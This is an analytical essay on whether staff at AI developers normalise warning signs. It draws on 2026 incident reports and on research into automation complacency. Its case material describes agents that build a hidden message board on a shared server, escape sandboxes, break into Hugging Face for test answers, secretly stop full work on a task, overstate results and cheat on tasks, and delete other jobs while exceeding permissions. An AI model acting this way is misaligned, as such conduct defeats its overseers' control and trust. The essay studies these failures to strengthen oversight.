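In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the risk depends on how models are used. For example, serious harm would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in checking what they did. The risk would be higher if models routinely carried out major technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. Staff use Mythos Preview both with and without frequent human interaction, but Anthropic didn't say how much of the work they do each way. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones.

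Developers could fill some of these gaps from records they already keep. The most useful figures might be the share of staff sessions on auto-approve in the weeks before and after each new model arrives, alongside the number of incidents per thousand sessions. Staff who gave a new model less freedom at first and more once it had done well would be responding to evidence about that model. If the share never dipped, they would be relying on the previous model's record instead.

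## How developers handled warning signs in 2026

People can't normalize a warning they never see. NASA's engineers saw the damage to the O-rings and came to accept it. Judging how AI developers behaved in 2026 therefore requires knowing when each problem began, who noticed it and when, and what they decided. The fullest record comes from OpenAI, whose agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

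### OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what they could do. A shared server supplied the software packages they needed. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents had been misusing this server since the spring.

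On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access.

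On 27 June a security tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. They apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before.

The server failed on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered how far the agents had got. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to their test.

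OpenAI didn't notice for another week. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July about agents' activity inside OpenAI started an investigation, and on 20 July staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

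### The decision to let the run continue

The decision of 27 June looks more like an O-ring decision than any other in the 2026 record. Staff saw a sign of danger, investigated it, judged it acceptable and carried on. The agents were taking a hacking test, so a network scan may have looked like part of the task. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed, but in this case staff saw the sign and understood much of it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

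One decision doesn't show that a standard had changed, though. In August OpenAI was still working out which kinds of agent behavior staff must escalate, so the on-call staff may have had no written standard to depart from. If this was the first alert of its kind, they misjudged it, but if they had already let many similar alerts pass, each harmless one may have made the next easier to dismiss, which would be normalization.

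The sighting in late May fits structural secrecy better. One team had seen the message board and responders saw it again a month later, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or what it meant. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI now says such behavior doesn't always fit its usual safety or security categories, so the team that first saw it may not have known whom to tell.

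When OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, it had repaired the route the agents used but hadn't dealt with why they were looking for one. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that can't solve a task as intended may keep looking for a way around it, even after a developer closes one route. OpenAI connected the unsolved tasks to the agents' search for workarounds only after the break-in.

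### Dismissed flags at Anthropic

Anthropic's most likely case of normalization involves the practice tasks, called environments, that it uses to train its models. A model earns a reward for completing each task, but a faulty environment can reward cheating. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides whether each flag is correct. Anthropic reported on 31 August that reviewers had dismissed some flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It didn't say when this happened or how often.

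By the spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, which put reviewers under pressure to keep up. They may also have had good reasons to expect false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 180 of the 900 sound ones. Two out of three flags would be false. A reviewer who has correctly dismissed dozens of false flags has good reason to expect more, but may start to read new flags less carefully.

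Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which suggests that they were too loose, though they may have been so from the start. The company could check whether standards slipped over time by having someone re-examine a random sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed each month. Standards slipped if the share of wrong dismissals rose with the workload, but if it stayed the same, the flags were probably just hard to judge.

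These mistakes matter because a model can learn harmful behavior from a faulty environment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that an earlier model had cheated on or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic's released models didn't go nearly as far in the same simulations. A few faulty environments among many good ones would presumably have a much weaker effect, but Anthropic suspects that the ones it failed to remove contributed to its own incidents.

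Anthropic tries not to reward or penalize a model's written reasoning during training, because this could teach the model to hide what it is doing. But the reasoning repeatedly leaked into the grading by accident, even after the company thought it had fixed the problem. According to figures thezvi quotes from the August risk report, this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 figure is an improvement on Mythos Preview, but it is more than 13 times the figure for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still treats any such leak as an error, so it has not lowered its standard to accept a few percent as normal.

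### Problems that nobody saw

In one of Anthropic's safety experiments, several agents searched for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. They shared a notebook, and a program scored their results. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay about the August report, one agent became concerned that the work amounted to evading safety monitoring. It decided to stop looking for new methods and only polish existing ones, and recorded that decision in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same. The scores still looked normal, and three days passed before someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

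The researchers didn't know about the partial refusal, so they hadn't accepted it as normal. Automation complacency made this failure of detection worse, since they were watching the scores but could have read the notebook at any time. thezvi doubts that Anthropic should want a model to go along with such a request at all, but agrees that a model that refuses part of a task should say so openly.

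The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a much longer failure. The filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping someone build a biological weapon didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept, and people read 62 that looked high-risk and weren't deliberate tests. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

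The filters had been missing from the start, so there was no earlier practice to drift away from. Snook's account of separate groups relying on one another may still help explain why the gap lasted so long. The people who built the filters could have assumed that they ran everywhere, and those who ran the feedback platforms could have assumed that someone else had added them. Anthropic did report misunderstandings of this kind in another case. Its training data was supposed to exclude certain published transcripts that show a model deceiving its trainers, but the filters failed for several model generations. Teams understood the filters' purpose differently, and staff discovered the problem only while investigating odd behavior in a new model.

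In another case from the August report, thezvi describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting other agents, and because of old instructions, these ran without permission checks or monitoring. People noticed when an agent deleted many other jobs, apparently by accident. Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, took the same kind of risk when she gave her agent access to a shared cluster. The case also looks like practical drift, because the old instructions, which someone presumably once thought reasonable, stayed in use on a system where they had become dangerous.

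### The October disclosures

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some cases involved websites of federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

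Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. The comparison is fair, but impact is a poor guide to how seriously to take a warning, because an agent that gets around a small limit to finish a task may also get around a more important limit. The note that an OpenAI agent left on a server in May, asking for a missing file, had no real-world impact.

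One would not expect a company that had come to see these cases as normal to publish them, although Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent once it had to notify the agencies. It withheld details to protect the organizations involved, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how staff responded. If "minimal impact" came to mean that an incident required no changes, the next report of this kind could become part of normalization.

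### Warnings that changed the plan

Anthropic also acted on several warnings before they led to harm. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. It had also learned to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Although the signs were faint, staff went back to a version from before the behavior appeared, losing only three days of training, and changed the environments.

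In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month so that staff could rebuild the system for checking them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after fixing it. In a later training run, a bug rewarded the bad behavior that a model was supposed to report. The behavior largely went away after staff fixed the bug, but Anthropic still restarted the run from a point before the error.

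Also in early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. One reason was that staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the company's older access controls and monitoring couldn't handle. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The company also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, a rare published example of a developer withdrawing access.

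These decisions came months before the July disclosures, so public embarrassment can't explain them. They are good evidence that Anthropic's staff had not stopped responding to danger. But a model that cheats is also a worse product, and a stolen model would be a commercial disaster, so safety mostly coincided with the company's interests. Anthropic also says its effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, where the break-ins occurred.

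OpenAI heeded a warning about its model for tasks lasting hours or days. After finding failures, it built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Other OpenAI staff let the ExploitGym run continue, so whether a company normalizes danger may depend a lot on which team sees the warning.

Both companies' summer pauses are weaker evidence because they came after agents had done damage. An accident can make an organization stop even when earlier warnings didn't, as when NASA stopped flying shuttles after Challenger. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and using the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. It also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and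 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August. In Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company said it needed time to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, which is also evidence of learning. On 25 June, it had corrected the summary of a safety report on Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. But the August report said the evidence could still support "very low", and thezvi points out that these levels have no strict definitions. A higher rating means more if the company must respond to it, for example by narrowing what agents may do until the rating falls.

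### How late discovery distorts the record

People learned about some of these problems long after they began.

| Problem | Began | Found or ended | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents refuse part of a task (Anthropic) | No date given | Three days later | 3 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Agents' message board (OpenAI) | 12 May 2026 | Late May 2026, by one team | About 2 weeks |
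| Break-in during a test (Anthropic) | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Missing biological-risk filters (Anthropic) | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months |

Delays like these make a company's recent record look better than it is. Suppose agents cause two serious incidents a month, and each takes six months to come to light. At any time, about 12 incidents are undiscovered. After three months of use, a new model has caused six of them, but nobody knows about any of the six yet. Meanwhile, people are finding out about the previous model's incidents, so the new model seems to be an improvement, and staff may give it wider permissions when they know least about it.

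Anthropic based its February case that Opus 4.6 was safe partly on the absence of warning signs in earlier models. A month earlier, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organizations' systems during a test, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The incident might not have changed the conclusion, because Anthropic attributes this kind of behavior to reckless pursuit of a task, and its February argument concerned models that consistently pursue harmful goals. But readers of the February report couldn't take the incident into account. The report also didn't mention the missing biological-risk filters, because Anthropic hadn't included the feedback platforms in its assessment.

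Some of what a company knows may also reach the public late. On 4 September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost inactive for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behavior. If OpenAI already knew about the posts, this wasn't structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, because someone at the company could have chosen to disclose them.

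Searching old records gives a more accurate view of past incidents, but at first it makes the company that searches look worse. By mid-September, OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents in several months of logs, while a developer that never looked would have reported none. Comparing companies by their number of known incidents therefore makes little sense without considering how thoroughly each one searched. A thorough search can also be reassuring, as when Anthropic went through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no further break-ins of similar severity.

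### New limits on what staff can decide

At the end of August, Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company now requires. Because software would enforce the requirement, employees couldn't gradually stop following it. The controls might have prevented the incident on the computing cluster, where old instructions turned off permission checks. They would also help people like Ruth's colleague, who copied her settings without knowing what they allowed.

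But the controls only target accidents. An engineer with a good reason to run an agent differently will presumably ask for an exception, and exceptions can become routine, as NASA's launch waivers did. Anthropic could guard against this by counting exceptions and giving each one an end date. The controls also don't stop the company from lowering the required level of protection for everyone.

OpenAI's expanded monitoring now pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the alert was real, so they would have had to stop the run if the new rule had covered it. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

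The weak point is that staff who are tired of pausing valuable experiments can keep them running by calling an alert a false positive. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flags for this reason. OpenAI should have someone outside the research team check a sample of dismissed alerts. Its planned system for ending a test automatically when nobody responds would help with missed alerts, but not with wrongly dismissed ones.

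OpenAI has also introduced a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff. Staff tend to carry their trust over from one model to the next, and the review ensures that someone examines the new model before they rely on it. It would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents were still being tested and only a few researchers used the main model involved. Restrictions on staff use of a finished model come too late if the model can cause harm during evaluation.

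Anthropic already has a review of this kind. According to thezvi, it is much shorter than the review for a full risk report and relies mostly on discussions among the people involved, with evidence largely from earlier versions of the model. For its unreleased Model 2, the company first allowed limited use where controls were better. That is a sensible way to gather fresh evidence, as long as someone can still say no after staff start to find the model useful.

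### METR's investigation

Outside investigators can ask questions that staff might avoid, but only about the events the company lets them examine. OpenAI asked the independent groups METR and Redwood Research to analyze the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis covers how the agents organized the attack. The limit excluded the sighting in late May and the decision of 27 June, the two events that would reveal the most about whether staff had come to accept such behavior.

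METR's agreement with Anthropic isn't limited to the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. The investigation was initially set to last eight weeks. Both sides must agree to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR has also been willing to find fault with the company's safety work. A METR staff member who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February judgment about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees.

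After the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company on 10 August whether anyone there, or at the firm that built the test environments, had noticed anything unusual before 23 July, such as unexpected internet traffic. He later wrote that its response hadn't addressed this, and asked again. METR could settle the question. If nobody noticed anything, the break-ins were a failure of detection. If someone saw the traffic and decided it was nothing to worry about, the break-ins would look much more like normalization.

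## Whether familiarity with the models makes insiders more prone to drift

Staff at AI developers use agents more than almost anyone else, and a simple argument suggests that this leads them to check their agents less than the risk warrants. They see more successful runs than other people do, and repeated success makes people check less, even when they are experts.

If heavy use of an agent makes people complacent, the effect applies to anyone who uses one as heavily as insiders do. An engineer at a bank who has run 1,000 sessions should be about as complacent as one at Anthropic who has run 1,000. Insiders would be more prone to drift only if they ran more sessions or saw something different in them.

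### What insiders see

Someone who runs more sessions sees more successes but also more failures. Suppose an agent makes a serious and visible mistake in one session out of 500. An insider who runs 20 sessions a day will see one about every five weeks, while a customer who runs two a day will see one about once a year. Insiders can also learn more about the models' faults. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its April risk report on Mythos Preview, but its technical staff could read them.

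Many of the runs that look successful may not be. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on hard tasks, the agents often overstated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and said they had finished. One agent ran a script to set up new computers, told him the job was done even though the script had printed errors, and mentioned the failure only when he asked. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time, and a second model reviewing the work was much more likely to miss the cheating when he hadn't told it to look for cheating.

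Greenblatt thinks AI company employees are especially likely to consider current models well aligned, though he admits it isn't easy to tell what people believe. He thinks Anthropic described these models too favorably partly because it had fitted them too closely to its own measurements and its staff's experience. For example, an agent might mislead its user in 10% of programming tasks and 10% of open-ended research tasks. Staff who mostly write programs would notice the problem there and might reduce it to 1%. They would then honestly report a tenfold improvement, while someone who uses the agent for research would see none. Insiders' experience would therefore be less representative than that of equally heavy users elsewhere, because developers fix the problems they personally encounter.

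Greenblatt's experience is unusual too. He gave agents very difficult tasks, often with no simple way to check the result, and let them run for a long time on their own. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to have far fewer problems. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, so his essay may be a poor guide to the models staff use now. But staff have been moving towards his way of working, with longer tasks and less supervision.

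An AI company employee who sometimes describes current models as fairly well aligned replied to the essay. The employee didn't dispute Greenblatt's observations but thought he had left out the good news. Current models don't seem to scheme against their developers, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. Many researchers had also feared that models would pretend to share their trainers' goals during real training, but this hasn't become a substantial problem so far. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, though he was less sure that no model games its training.

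Greenblatt was comparing agents with an honest colleague, while the employee was comparing them with a schemer. An agent can behave better than a schemer and still give Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, a misleading summary of its night's work. If people once expected honest reports and now settle for agents that don't scheme, their standard has slipped. But the employee suspects that many people expected models this capable to behave worse, even if some now deny it. Written predictions from a few years ago could help establish what people expected.

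### Complacency in the laboratory

The claim that success makes people check less comes from research on automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well people noticed the malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the system was their only task, they noticed failures very well in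 both conditions.

Some of the constant automation performed poorly throughout, so the result may have as much to do with predictability as with success. Insiders' agents change with every new model, which might help keep insiders alert if they notice the differences. But an engineer who oversees several agents while doing her own work is more like the busy participants than the ones who only had to watch.

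*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested whether a longer run of success makes complacency worse. In the study, 88 engineering students monitored the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students could check each diagnosis against the raw data, and the researchers warned them always to do so. Half the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

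| | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

A single earlier failure cut the overall error rate from about 20% to under 5%, while the number of successes made no significant difference. Students who had seen no failure rated the aid as more trustworthy over the first hour and a half, but their checking didn't measurably decline during that time.

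This counts against the idea that people check less with each further success. Complacency may set in after a handful of good results and then change little. If so, the length of Ruth's clean record matters less than whether she has ever seen her agent do harm. But the groups were small, and the longest sessions lasted about two hours. Insiders have months to form habits, and usually no researcher has recently warned them.

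Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the data they needed to reject it, but four of those five apparently hadn't taken in what they saw. Similarly, a record that an engineer opened every file an agent changed doesn't prove that she would have noticed a bad change.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent complacency about automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice doesn't overcome it, though it may not be equally strong in both groups. Skill at a task is also different from knowing how the automation fails. An expert programmer may be good at spotting bugs and still not expect an agent to hide a failed test.

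### When less checking is too little

Even if insiders do check less, they may be right to. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause eight hours of repair work, and reading a command always reveals the problem. Reading then saves an average of about 29 seconds of repair work per command, so it is worth spending up to that long on each. If a better model makes such mistakes a tenth as often, only about three seconds are worth spending, and an engineer who cut her reading time to match would be learning from evidence.

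Now suppose she gives the agent access to a shared cluster, where a mistake would destroy 80 hours of other people's work instead of eight hours of her own. Each command is again worth 29 seconds of review. Daily use can teach her how often the agent makes mistakes, but not how much damage the worst one would do. Familiarity is therefore more likely to mislead people when they widen an agent's access than when they keep using it for the same work.

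### The certainty trough

There is also reason to expect insiders to be more doubtful than other people. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied nuclear missile guidance systems, found that confidence in a technology depends on how close people are to producing the knowledge about it. The people who produce that knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they know which judgments and shortcuts went into the tests. People who are committed to the technology but only see the results are the most certain. People who distrust the institutions behind it, or favor a rival technology, are the least certain. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among committed users "the certainty trough".

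Working at an AI company doesn't necessarily put someone on the doubtful side of the trough. An engineer who maintains the billing system and uses Claude all day knows about its alignment mainly from her colleagues' reports, while the researcher who built the alignment tests knows what they leave out. AI companies don't publish how many staff do each kind of work, but far more people probably use agents than test their alignment, which would put most insiders in the trough.

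People can also produce one kind of knowledge and rely on others for another kind. Anthropic's evaluation staff, for instance, produced evidence about the models but relied on Irregular for their knowledge of the test environments.

Some public statements fit MacKenzie's idea. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes two Anthropic employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But people who are already worried may choose to work on alignment, so their jobs may not have caused their concern.

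*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a different impression among several employees of leading AI companies, who think executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. Both impressions could be accurate if senior researchers work closely with the evidence while executives mostly see summaries of it. Executives would then be in the trough, even though they know more than almost anyone outside the companies.

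A company could test whether heavy use or distance from the evidence matters more by comparing alignment researchers with product engineers who use agents equally often for similar work. If heavy use makes people complacent, both groups would probably give their agents about the same permissions. If producing the evidence makes people doubtful, the researchers would probably give narrower ones.

### What staff believe and what they allow

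Many insiders don't sound complacent. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. In July, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

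Visible failures seem to have added to these worries. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader change in how the companies think about scaling safely. This fits the laboratory finding that one failure can outweigh many successes. But people who talk to reporters or sign letters aren't a random sample of staff, so these accounts can't show how common the worries are.

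Insiders' fears about AI concern public release and future models more than the settings an engineer chooses day to day. An engineer can believe that a future model might kill everyone and still let today's agent run any Python command, because she thinks it is too weak to do much harm. Her view may be consistent, but her fear of future models won't protect the computing cluster from the agent she is running now.

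Anthropic's use of its models shows the same gap between concern and practice. Axios reported that in August, when Anthropic raised its risk estimate, the company was using both Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, other agent work and generating data. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Doing so would reduce the risk of outside misuse, but staff would rely on models that some of them consider too dangerous to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

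Better evidence would compare what staff believe about agents with how they use them. Anthropic has published auto-approve rates by experience only for ordinary users. The staff survey behind its February judgment about automated research, which METR criticized, covered just 16 people. If one employee in ten had seen a serious problem, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. A larger survey would be less likely to miss them, but it wouldn't show how carefully people check agents' work. The company could ask engineers how often they think agents exceed their authority, then compare the answers with its logs and with each engineer's settings.

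Staff complacency would also weaken Anthropic's risk assessments. In April the company counted pilot use by staff as evidence that Mythos Preview was unlikely to attempt serious harm, along with alignment tests, monitoring of training and experience with earlier models. It described its sources of evidence as "often independent", but pilot use and experience with earlier models depend partly on staff noticing trouble. If complacent staff report fewer problems, the next assessment will look better and may justify giving agents more authority. To guard against this, Anthropic would need to know what share of problems its staff notice.

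### Planted failures

One remedy with some experimental support is to let people experience failures before failures have real consequences. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analyzed results from 23 students who used an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. They warned all the students that the automated aid might fail. During training, about half also saw it fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults.

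In the test that followed, the aid missed another fault. Of the students who had experienced failures during training, 18% overlooked it, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. The next time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 18% and 22%. The warned students had apparently learned nearly as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from their training.

However, the training didn't help with a different kind of failure. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that used wrong diagnoses in training. Students who had seen them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch more closely for faults that the aid had failed to report.

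AI developers could plant errors in agents' work, much as many companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The harness could occasionally show an engineer a command that goes beyond her request, and block it even if she approves it. For finished work, the company could add a fault to a copy of the agent's changes, or a false claim to its summary, and correct it before anyone relied on it. Learning about one kind of failure may not carry over to another, so the company should plant several kinds, such as a deletion that covers too much, a borrowed access token and a summary that omits a failed test. It should also tell engineers what a planted command would have done, because people often find near misses reassuring.

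Planting errors would also show what share of errors people notice, which Ruth needs to know before she relies on her clean record. But real errors may be subtler than planted ones, and people would then notice a smaller share of them than the test measured.

Staff might also dismiss a real incident as a drill. The company could reduce this risk by asking them to report every suspicious action in the same way and having a separate team identify the planted ones. It would also have to keep the planted misbehavior out of its training data, which may be hard, since Anthropic's filters for transcripts of a deceptive model failed for a long time.

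The exercises would probably need repeating. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust in the aid slowly recovered after an early failure, although they kept checking more thoroughly for the rest of the session. The experiment can't show whether this caution lasts for months.

Planted commands wouldn't help engineers who no longer read commands. For someone like Ruth, who leaves her agent running overnight, a better exercise would be to plant a bad change in a copy of the training data and see whether she finds it in the morning.

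## Whether commitment to the mission makes insiders more prone to drift

Many people at AI developers believe, roughly, that their employer's success could affect whether humanity survives. An engineer at a bank probably doesn't believe this about her employer, even if she uses agents as heavily as Ruth, the hypothetical engineer who began leaving her agents running overnight. The belief could make staff at AI developers more careful with agents or give them reasons to take risks that other engineers would refuse.

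Commitment could lead to drift in at least four ways. Staff may see delay as dangerous, struggle to reverse an earlier decision, feel that their good work entitles them to some leniency, or end up among people who all agree with them.

### When delay looks dangerous

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that careful companies have to keep building. In a 30 November essay quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Critics reply that such companies speed up the race they fear. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical essay, argues that the founders' other work could not make up for the harm they did by starting a "safety-first" company that in practice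 competed on capabilities.

The debate is about whole companies, but the same reasoning could affect how Ruth supervises her agent. The bank's engineer weighs the risk of an unwatched agent against a late project. If Ruth thinks a rival's AI might kill everyone, she weighs that risk against something far worse than a delay, and almost any shortcut can look justified. She would then loosen her standard for a reason unrelated to how safe the agent is.

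The argument that a company must stay at the frontier is much weaker when applied to one engineer's permission settings than to the whole company. Suppose closer supervision of agents took 2% of staff time and slowed progress equally. The company would lose about a week a year. Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks when it postponed training its next model. An engineer can therefore believe the frontier argument and still read the commands that affect a shared cluster. Nobody has published evidence on how often engineers use this argument when they choose permissions.

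### Escalation, licensing and selection

In a 1976 experiment, the organizational psychologist Barry Staw found that people may put more money into a failing choice because they made it themselves. Business students played managers who divided a company's research funds between two divisions. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it more in the next round than students who had inherited the choice or whose pick had done well.

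This escalation of commitment could explain why an engineer who had argued for giving agents cluster access would defend it after an accident. It can't explain drift during a long run of successes, because the students in Staw's study escalated after bad news. At AI companies, the bad news came in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by pausing some training. Individual engineers may still have kept their settings.

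Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something they would otherwise avoid. An alignment researcher might skip a check on her agent because she has spent all week making AI safer. In 2015, Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found a fairly small effect, but published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones. Her team had also tried and failed three times to reproduce an influential result. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for publication bias in 2019, their estimates ranged from no effect to a small one. Most of this research concerns things like donations and prejudice, so it is a weak basis for predicting how engineers supervise agents.

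In 1987, Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations become more uniform because they attract and hire people who fit, while people who don't fit tend to leave. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 engineers doubt that agents should have so much authority. If 30% of the doubters and 10% of the others leave each year, about 10 doubters and 65 others remain after two years. The doubters' share has fallen from 20% to 13% without anyone changing their mind.

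Doubters who leave one AI company may join another. Jan Leike led alignment work at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticized its priorities. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a list of people who signed a 2026 letter on slowing AI development, copied from the letter's website, which identifies him as an Anthropic employee. Such moves may leave one developer with fewer doubters and another with more, so insiders may not behave as a single group.

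### Columbia and the "can-do" culture

NASA is the best-documented case of a committed organization that drifted, and it drifted twice. On 1 February 2003, 17 years after the loss of Challenger, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of foam from its fuel tank had struck the left wing 82 seconds after launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's designers hadn't expected foam strikes, so the first one was a warning. Engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying. Foam may have come off on every mission, and staff came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this loss a lower classification than earlier ones from the same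 place, and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

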